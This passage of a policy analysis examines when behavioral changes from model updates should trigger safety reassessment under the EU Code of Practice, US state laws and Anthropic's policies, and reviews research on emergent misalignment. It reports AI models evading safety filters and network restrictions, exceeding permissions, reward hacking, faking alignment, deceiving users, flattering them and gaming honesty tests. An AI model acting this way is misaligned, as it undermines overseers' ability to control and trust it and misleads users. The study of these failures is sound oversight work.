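
1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
3. a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive
4. a tendency to hallucinate, produce misinformation or obscure where information came from
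5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. lawlessness, meaning a lack of reasonable regard for the legal duties a person would have in the same situation, or for other people's legally protected interests
8. pursuit of goals, harmful resistance to having them changed, or power-seeking
9. collusion with other AI models or systems
10. poor coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems

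In a talk that FAR.AI published as *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, said he had probably never seen classifications of dangerous capabilities, propensities and affordances as good as those in this part of the chapter. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reads the chapter as requiring developers to look for risk beyond capabilities.

The list is more useful for deciding what to examine than for deciding when to reassess. Its first item could cover almost any behavior a developer did not want, and its sixth is hard to separate from capability. Nearly every round of post-training will slightly change something on the list. Whether to reassess therefore depends mostly on how one interprets "materially", which the chapter's glossary does not define.

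Other parts of the chapter help a developer notice a change. The Model Report must describe the model's propensities and how they differ from those of the developer's other models. It must also specify how the developer intends the model to behave, including its system prompt and the topics it should refuse to discuss, which provides a written standard to compare the next version with. After release, the developer must gather information about the model's propensities, and the chapter suggests methods such as user feedback, public leaderboards and anonymous reporting channels. A lasting change in propensities can oblige the developer to review its whole framework.

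### Where capability still decides

The chapter's behavioral trigger operates under the EU's AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the chapter, a risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Small, cheap models hallucinate and show bias too, often more than advanced ones do, so a developer could argue that harm from these behaviors isn't specific to advanced capabilities and therefore isn't systemic, even if its popular model causes far more of it than a small model would. The legal definition and the chapter's sources of risk both include reach, but a risk must still be linked to advanced capabilities.

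Capability also has priority when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The chapter names four risks that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may also include propensities. A change in behavior could therefore set off a long reassessment that leaves the model in the same tier. The tier alone doesn't decide whether the risk is acceptable, because the developer must also consider its other findings, including any tests of propensity, and leave a safety margin in case its safeguards weaken. But a developer whose tiers mention only capabilities hasn't stated in advance how much bad behavior would be too much.

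The test for a "similarly safe or safer" model has another weakness. A developer can compare a new version with a reference model that has already passed a full assessment, and the previous version can serve as the reference. For a given systemic risk, the new version qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could come about.
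2. On relevant light benchmarks, the new version scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible error and small capability gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities, affordances, safeguards or other characteristics that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

The benchmark condition makes sense for a test of virology, where a higher score means more danger. On an honesty test, a higher score is usually better, so a less honest version would score lower and pass. The developer could fix this by scoring lies instead of truthful answers, but the wording suggests that the drafters had capabilities in mind. The condition also doesn't account for conduct that can go wrong in either direction, such as refusing too much or too little.

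The third condition includes propensities, but it counts only differences that the developer knows about. A company that runs a few quick capability benchmarks and no behavior tests will know of very few. To limit this problem, the chapter requires a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. Monitoring after release may also reveal a hidden change, but only after the update has reached users.

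A version that passes the test is exempt from several duties, including independent outside testing and the six-monthly report, but not from reassessment after a material change. But a developer that had just judged its new version similarly safe could easily conclude that nothing had materially undermined its earlier justification.

### A more flattering update under the Code

Suppose a developer retrains the personality of one of its most capable models. In tests, the old version praised a flawed business plan in 30 of 100 conversations, and the new version praised it in 45. The model's capability scores and tools haven't changed. Must the developer fully reassess the model before launch?

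Sycophancy isn't among the ten propensities, but the list is not exhaustive. The chapter's glossary defines deception as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and a model that keeps telling people their bad plans are good seems to fit. The rate of sycophancy has risen by half, which is hard to call immaterial. Measure 7.6 gives a material change in propensities as an example of a ground for updating the report, so the report should be updated.

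A lawyer for the developer could reply that the trigger concerns the justification for accepting systemic risks. If the Model Report never relied on the model's candor, the update hasn't undermined anything in it. The chapter's recitals support this reading because, under them, developers should interpret the chapter's terms with a focus on systemic risk and keep their efforts proportionate to that risk.

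The answer then depends on whether flattery contributes to a systemic risk. The best candidate is harmful manipulation, which every developer must assess anyway. The chapter defines it as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and singles out long conversations in which people can't detect the influence. A flattering chatbot has long conversations with a large population. But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a purpose, and a developer that accidentally rewarded praise had none. When developers look for further systemic risks, they must also draw on a list of examples that includes risks to public mental health. But such a risk would count only if it were specific to advanced capabilities, and a much weaker model can also tell users what they want to hear. The developer might argue that its model is no worse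 than older ones in this respect. A critic might reply that an advanced model flatters more persuasively because it remembers past conversations and understands the user better.

Both readings are defensible. The wording of Measure 7.6 favors reassessment, but the definition of systemic risk makes it easier for a developer to decline to reassess. The answer depends largely on what the developer wrote in its first report. If it argued that the model would not manipulate people because it is candid with them, the update undermines that argument and the developer must reassess. If it argued only that the model is not persuasive enough to be dangerous, it has a reasonable case for proceeding without reassessment. This gives developers a reason to leave claims about good conduct out of their reports, at least while they can still rely on a model's limited abilities.

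Other changes in behavior are easier to classify. If an update makes an agent more likely to evade its operators' instructions, it bears directly on loss of control, which the chapter links to misalignment, deception and resistance to having goals changed. If an update makes a model with dangerous cyber skills refuse fewer requests for attack code, it weakens a safeguard, because the chapter counts training a model to refuse as a safety mitigation. In both cases, a material change should lead to reassessment even if all capability scores stay the same. The Code is therefore fairly firm on behavior connected with catastrophe, but it is uncertain how far it covers the everyday behavior that most users would notice.

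OpenAI's own conditions for revising its reports, as Blockport describes them, seem narrower than Measure 7.6, because they leave out changes in propensity.

### American laws on modified models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with almost the same rule for updates. Each requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, but they do not define how much post-training, or what kind, makes a modification substantial.

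California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves that decision to the companies. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must explain in its published framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The framework must also describe the thresholds it uses to identify models with "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A company could comply by defining a substantial modification by capability alone. If it chose to include behavior, the law would oblige it to follow that definition, so cautious lawyers would advise it to promise less, as in the EU.

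The California law covers conduct, but mainly after something has gone wrong. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade control, and models that act without meaningful human oversight to carry out cyberattacks or what would be serious crimes if a person committed them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An update that made such deception more likely would not trigger the reporting duty until the deception occurred. The more flattering update described above would fall outside the law unless the developer's own criteria covered it. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill notes that lawmakers merged an earlier definition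 of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, but the provision on thresholds kept its focus on capabilities.

An amendment brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it replaced the act's framework requirements with California's and added the transparency report. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. One remaining difference is that the act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write implementing rules, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes. That office could perhaps specify when a change in behavior makes a modification substantial.

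The engrossed version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's wording on modified models and requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law still requires reports on new and substantially modified models. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own criteria for a substantial modification. But if those criteria mentioned only capability, the company could ship a less honest model without a new report, and the auditor would find no breach.

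| Rule | Which updates qualify | What the developer must do | Does a change in behavior alone qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Those that materially undermine the case for accepting systemic risks | Finish a full reassessment before releasing a deliberate change | Yes, if it is material and bears on a systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Substantially modified versions, as the developer defines them | Publish a report before or at release | Only if the developer's criteria include it |
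| New York RAISE Act | The same, unless the state writes its own rule | Publish a report before or at release | Only if the developer's criteria or a state rule include it |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California | Publish a report before or at release, and hire a yearly auditor | Only if the developer's criteria include it |

### Support for monitoring without a trigger

Some people who worry about changes in behavior still don't ask for a full reassessment. The Future Society studied 143 entries in the update logs of Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI from October 2023 to January 2025. It judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, for example through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment, and that only 4.8% focused on safety and security. These figures are based on the potential effects of each type of update, not on measured harm. They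 probably also understate changes in behavior, because companies can't report side effects they haven't noticed.

The Future Society opens its article with an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Yet it recommends comprehensive risk assessments only for updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms. Minor improvements could get a simplified assessment or none, and developers would monitor how updates affect behavior over time. An update that changed only a model's personality would not clearly require a comprehensive assessment, even if it had the same fault as the GPT-4o update that prompted the article.

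The proposed triggers are already broad. If the updates that could increase risk are roughly the ones The Future Society wants developers to assess in full, there were about 87 in 16 months, or a little more than one a month for each company. Requiring a full reassessment for every marked change in behavior as well would add to that number. Monitoring takes much less work, but it finds a harmful change only after the update is released, so it can't replace checking the new version's behavior before launch.

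## The case for different reviews for different changes

The third position falls between monitoring alone and fully reassessing every behavioral shift, and it matches the review to the change. It requires a full reassessment when a model gains dangerous capability and a release gate when its behavior shifts. If behavior shifts in a model that has already passed a capability threshold, the developer must do both.

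| What the tests find | Model below every capability threshold | Model past a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No marked change | Release | Release |
| Behavior has shifted | Hold at the release gate | Hold at the gate and reassess in full |
| Dangerous capability has grown | Reassess in full | Reassess in full |

None of the frameworks and laws described so far follows this scheme as a whole, but developers already practice parts of it.

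### Why the threshold matters

One reason for tiers is that assessments tend to be worse when they are frequent. Anthropic's first policy called for a comprehensive assessment every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, explaining in the policy's changelog that the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods. A developer that fully reassessed its model after every change in behavior would have the same problem more often. A release gate avoids this problem because software can do most of the comparing.

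The other reason is that propensity matters most once a model is capable enough to do serious damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, effective February 2026) describes this progression for AI sabotage. While sabotage is merely plausible, a developer can make a simple argument that it won't happen, based mostly on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably also need support from monitoring, limits on access, and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. Anthropic recommends this approach to the whole industry but does not promise to follow it regardless of what competitors do.

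Anthropic had already started to act on similar reasoning. Its earlier policy required an argument about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) says that by the time it released Claude Opus 4.5, ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company liked. It therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

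When a model has passed a capability threshold, a behavioral shift should prompt a full reassessment only if it bears on that threshold. If every behavioral shift in such a model needed one, the tiers would save less and less work as models improve. Anthropic says it can't be fully confident whether its recent models can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it already treats them as if they can. Under that rule, nearly all of its updates that changed behavior would need a full reassessment. For a model that could help make a biological weapon, a drop in refusals of biology requests matters a great deal, but a more flattering tone probably doesn't.

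### The procedure

A developer could run the scheme in five steps:

1. Before training the update, it writes down which behaviors and capabilities it will test, how much change it will accept in each, and who may waive a limit. These limits are the margins, and they should be wide enough that chance alone seldom exceeds them.
2. It gives the old and new versions the same tasks, with the same system prompt and tools. These paired tests are cheap enough to run on every update, like the light automated tests in the EU's Code.
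3. It compares each difference with its margin. It also compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, since five updates that each add 0.4 percentage points would all stay within a margin of 0.5 and together add 2 points.
4. If a result exceeds its margin, it escalates according to the table above.
5. If someone waives a margin, it records who did so, on what evidence and for how long.

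Suppose a company retrains its coding agent to finish more tasks without interrupting the user. It runs the old and new versions on 2,000 tasks that tempt an agent to exceed its permissions, and on other, shorter tests.

| Test | Old version | New version | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unauthorized action | 0.6% (12 tasks) | 1.7% (34 tasks) | Rise of 0.5 points | Exceeded |
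| Refusals of requests for attack code | 97% | 96% | Fall of 2 points | Within margin |
| Guesses stated as fact | 4.0% | 3.8% | Rise of 1 point | Within margin |
| Success on simulated cyberattacks | 41% | 42% | Rise of 3 points | Within margin |

The update fails on unauthorized actions. Engineers look at the 34 cases and find that the new training penalized the agent for asking questions, so it stopped asking for permission too. They remove the penalty for requests for permission and retrain. On a fresh set of tasks the rate is 0.7%, and the company ships the update without calling in its weapons or cybersecurity experts.

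Suppose customers like the bolder version and the company wants to keep it. If the model is below every threshold, the person named in step 1 may waive the margin but must give reasons. If the model has passed a threshold for cyberattacks, nobody may waive the margin, and the company has to reassess.

The reassessment might find a problem that the gate missed. Say the company's monitor caught 95% of the old agent's unauthorized actions but catches only 80% of the new agent's, because they look different. Undetected unauthorized actions then rise from 3 in 10,000 of these tasks to 34 in 10,000. That is more than an elevenfold increase, while the overall rate of unauthorized actions, which the gate measured, has not quite tripled.

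### What prompts a Risk Report at Anthropic

Anthropic's current policy has some of these features. Since version 3.0, it has required the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, and must include the results of both capability and alignment evaluations. It must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Not every new release gets its own Risk Report.

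Between reports, version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model in two situations:

- The company releases a model to the public that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has analyzed. It then has 30 days to publish.

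Both analyses can discuss a model's propensities, but a change in propensities can prompt an analysis only under the second rule. A new public model that was no more capable than the last but much less honest would not prompt one under the first rule, though it might under the second if Anthropic's own staff also used it and the dishonesty made sabotage more likely. This difference makes some sense because Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

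Behavior has nevertheless changed Anthropic's conclusions. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety and performance document released with the models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. The new rating came from its August Risk Report. A report was due every three to six months anyway, and under the timing rules the incidents were not a reason to publish one sooner.

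The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August would be well suited to a behavioral trigger. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The next three are about conduct:

- Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior without anyone knowing is very unlikely.
- Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.

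Later claims concern safeguards and the completeness of the analysis. An update could undermine any of the three claims about conduct without making the model more capable. That would be a reason to reassess under the EU's Code, but under Anthropic's policy reassessment could wait for the next report unless the second rule applied.

### Two system cards compared

System cards partly fill this gap, because Anthropic publishes one with each model release and says in it how the model affects the latest Risk Report. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier but posed a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, though still a very low one. (Sonnet 5 was also more capable than those models, so the rise need not mean that it behaved worse.)

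Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) shows how much behavioral testing a major release can get. The alignment section covers monitoring of the model in internal use, a review of its training data, an automated audit in simulated scenarios, studies of its internal workings, and several honesty tests. One of these tests, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. The amount of capability testing, by contrast, depends on the model. Anthropic may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, if the model doesn't advance the capability frontier.

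Opus 5 had better audit results than any earlier Anthropic model. In internal use, it occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, about the same rate as for Mythos 5, and the model made them to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. Its honesty results were more mixed. Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 overall but made slightly more false factual claims, and surprisingly often it stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. If a margin for overconfidence had been set in advance, someone would have had to decide whether that was acceptable.

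Opus 5.5 followed in September and did better on the audit. A Japanese news report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026), says that the audit covered about 2,000 scenarios and that attempts to exceed set limits fell by about 85% from Opus 5. The remaining attempts were minor, and the model reported them itself. Yet Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from very low for Opus 5 to low for Opus 5.5, because the rating also reflected the incidents with earlier models. A gate based only on audit scores would have recorded an improvement and missed the increase in rated risk.

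Refusals, by contrast, mostly weakened. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly when the requests concerned illegal substances. In longer conversations, its handling of biological weapons improved, but its handling of surveillance and influence operations got worse. As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested, while its scores on cyberattack tests matched or exceeded those of Opus 5. Under the middle position, a model with this combination of weaker refusals and strong cyber skills would need both reviews.

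Anthropic examined both capability and behavior before release. It also ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, and Mynavi News reports that the company automatically sends many cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. The protection therefore doesn't depend entirely on Opus 5.5's refusals. But the policy sets no limit on how far refusals may fall from one model to the next, so readers of the card can see the decline without knowing how large a decline would have stopped the launch.

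### Other developers and earlier checks

OpenAI runs something close to a paired test. According to the blogger Zvi's *GPT 5.5*, the company compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor on requests resembling real traffic. The new model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often, but it invented tool results and presented partial answers as complete much less often. OpenAI thought false positives might explain some of the unfavorable results and planned to investigate. Zvi replied that a company without time to investigate flaws in its test has to assume the worst until it does. Setting a margin before the test would make that assumption the default.

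Meta has tested behavior even though its framework, which is about catastrophic outcomes, doesn't require it. Its preparedness report on Code World Model, a coding model whose weights Meta published in 2025, includes an honesty test alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. The score from such a test can serve as the baseline for paired tests of later versions. The case for testing before release is especially strong when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't recall them once people have downloaded them.

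A release gate can also come too late. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was still unreleased, so a check at launch would not have prevented the breach. The safety cases that OpenAI has proposed for frontier training runs would come earlier. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a similar rule, under which companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Paired tests could support either plan if developers ran them on snapshots of the model during training. But a safety case for every small training run would require the work that tiers are meant to avoid, so these proposals seem better suited to the largest runs.

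### Pressure to waive the gate

People who favor a behavioral trigger can object that a company under pressure to launch will waive its own requirements. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, make the final decision on Risk Reports and any resulting deployment plans. They normally inform the board afterward. The board must approve a report in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, welcomes the reports but observes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

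Outside testing of behavior is limited too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 before its release. It tested whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research but did not assess its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Commercial pressure may also be growing. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.7 trillion, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* quotes critics who fear that the listing will push the company to develop AI more aggressively.

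Defenders of tiers can fairly reply that the same executives would also sign off on a full reassessment, so a company willing to waive a gate could as easily write itself a lenient report. They can also cite Mathur's report that Anthropic showed restraint by postponing training of its next frontier model for at least six weeks to improve safety and security, although Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Still, a waived gate is easier to miss than a lenient reassessment because gates are quick, frequent and internal. The record in step 5 is a real check only if someone outside the chain of command reads it.

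Anthropic has some of the necessary procedures. At least 200 employees must receive each unredacted Risk Report, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can demand an external review. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low, which suggests that outside reviewers can disagree in public. But an external review is mandatory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information.

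Even the first of those conditions is now hard to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American regulators on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A company using the tiered procedure would have to decide which column of the table such a model belongs in. The cautious choice is to treat an uncertain case as past the threshold, as Anthropic does for biological weapons.

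Amodei's proposal would reduce the need to trust the company. He wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test frontier models, evaluators to have access like that of employees, and regulators to be able to block a model's release or internal use. Under this system, a developer could still run its own gates on routine updates, but it would have to justify its waivers to someone who doesn't profit from the launch.

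### Tuning to the test

Defenders of capability triggers worry that once an honesty score can block a launch, engineers have a reason to raise it any way they can. If the test rewards phrases such as "I'm not certain", training can teach the model to say them more often without making it any better at recognizing when it is guessing. A developer that uses its own models as graders may not notice, because the graders could share the model's weaknesses. Capability tests also give engineers a reason to cheat, but a working exploit is harder to fake than an expression of uncertainty.

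A developer can make tuning harder by keeping some test questions from the training team, replacing them regularly, and checking the scores against conduct in real use. Anthropic does the last of these by monitoring internal use. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it has also broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. When the tests change, however, new scores can't be compared with old ones, so the developer has to run the old model through the new tests as well. This is why step 2 calls for paired tests rather than published scores.

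These precautions won't completely prevent tuning to the test, but tuning makes passing results less trustworthy than failing ones. A model that stays within every margin may have learned to look honest on the test, while one that exceeds a margin despite its developer's efforts to pass has probably changed in a way that should be examined before launch. Behavioral margins are therefore more useful for stopping a bad update than for certifying a good one, and a developer shouldn't rely on a passing result to show that a model past a capability threshold is safe.

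## Can training change behavior and leave capability where it was?

Behavioral margins are useful only if behavior can change without a change in capability, because otherwise a capability test would flag every update worth reassessing. Researchers have tested whether this happens by retraining models toward a narrow aim, such as a friendlier tone, and then measuring their behavior and their scores on standard tests of knowledge and skill.

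### Training a model to be warm

The experiment most like an ordinary product update is in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their factual content. They then retrained GPT-4o and four open-weight models of 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, each on the rewritten conversations.

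The warm versions gave more wrong answers than the originals on all four sets of factual questions. The error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but none of the four task averages is that high.) The warm versions were also more sycophantic. When a user added a wrong guess, for instance that the capital of France is London, the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

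Meanwhile, the models scored about the same as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. The exception was the smallest model, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm versions also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so retraining alone doesn't explain the result. Warm replies were also shorter, but warmth still added 6.99 points to the error rate after the researchers adjusted for length.

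The gap between the warm and original models varied with the user's mood, widening to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowing to 5.24 when the user was deferential. A defender of capability triggers could object that trivia and medical questions test capability, so capability did change. But a model that had forgotten the answers would presumably miss them whatever the user's mood. The warm models may have lost some knowledge too, but the MMLU scores suggest that the four larger ones did not lose much.

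Developers can get a weaker version of this effect without training. Ibrahim and colleagues used system prompts to instruct three unmodified models to be warm. The drop in performance was smaller and less consistent than with training, but it still reached 14 points in Qwen-32b when users stated wrong beliefs. A capability test run without the system prompt would show no difference, because the model itself hasn't changed.

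### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Refusals may have survived the warmth training because the researchers deliberately kept examples of refusals in the data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had earlier found, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that refusals can weaken even when the training data contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each response for harm from 1 to 5.

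After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on Alpaca, one of these collections, 31.8% of its responses received the highest harm rating. Mixing safety examples into the data lowered the rate to 19.7% at best, which was still higher than the original model's. Qi and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models kept their ordinary abilities. They suggest that training purely for helpfulness may make a model less cautious, or that the model may partly forget its earlier safety training.

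Refusals also generally weakened more when each training step was allowed to change the model more or used fewer examples. An engineer could therefore alter a model's refusals by changing these settings, without changing the data. Both models are now several generations old, and refusals may weaken less in later ones.

Something similar can happen with sycophancy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work by Nghiem and colleagues in which long fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models less resistant to sycophancy.

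### Narrow training with broad effects

Warmth and sycophancy are at least related, but Betley and colleagues found a side effect with no obvious connection to the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, and that the model then told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity when asked questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

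Kaplan notes that the same code had little effect when the training data presented it as serving an educational purpose, so the model may be picking up the intent behind its training examples. Another possible explanation is that the training strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model. Researchers have not settled on an explanation.

Reinforcement learning can have similar effects, which matters more for commercial updates because developers use so much of it. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, summarized by Kaplan, a model learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments. It then behaved badly on six evaluations, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to be aligned. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked aligned in chat and would have passed a release gate that tested only conversation, but it continued to misbehave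 when it worked as an agent.

Neither result shows by itself that capability stayed the same. Domingues and colleagues measured both behavior and capability. They made 104 retrained models by fine-tuning eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behavior with 3,202 questions and tasks, leaving out any from the same subject area as the training data. To measure capability, they used tests of science knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

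They express each change in behavior as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

**shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)**

If a model deceived in 50% of cases before training and in 71% after, the shift is 0.42. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. Coherence is the share of responses that make sense.

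| Model | Capability (points) | Coherence (points) | Deception (shift) | Sycophancy (shift) | Refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | −23.0 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | −11.1 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −26.5 | 0.408 | 0.223 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | −14.2 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | −16.7 | 0.583 | 0.005 | +3.8 |
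| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | −12.9 | 0.334 | 0.173 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

Average capability changed by no more than 1.7 points in six of the eight models, and deception rose substantially in five of those six. To check whether the bad answers in the training data were responsible, the researchers also trained models on the prompts from 12 of the datasets, paired with good answers instead, and those models barely changed.

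Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case. Retraining hardly changed its capability, coherence, sycophancy or refusals, but its deception score rose by very roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. The deception test is harsh, though. The eight models failed it 46% to 70% of the time even before retraining, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary conversations.

The other models are harder to interpret because most of them became less coherent. Domingues and colleagues scored behavior only on coherent responses, and Qwen3-8B produced far fewer of these after training. A model that is incoherent more often has arguably lost some capability, whatever its benchmark scores. Qwen3.8-27B, at the bottom of the table, may be an exception only because of the training method. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and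 it reached fewer of this model's components.

The eight behaviors also changed separately. Among pairs of retrained models with identical scores on the short list of questions that Betley and colleagues used, 68% still differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The largest difference was usually in deception.

### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Emergent misalignment is less common than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions because the answers were interesting. The model gave misaligned answers to those questions 20% of the time, but the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Kaplan cites a study by Dickson of nine open models, in which training on insecure code raised misalignment from 0.07% to only 0.68%.

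Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 points. They then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a version trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant loss of alignment. Its alignment then fell sharply while it learned the last few percent. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

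This is good news for developers, but it doesn't show that capability tests are enough. For most of that DeepSeek run, behavior got much worse while the skill hardly changed, so a test of the skill would have given almost no warning. A developer can stop at the right step only if it measures behavior during training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training datasets. Earlier work had suggested that a little corrective training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. Their results make it hard to predict which updates will cause misalignment, and give reason to distrust any experiment that uses only one dataset.

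### Comparisons across many models

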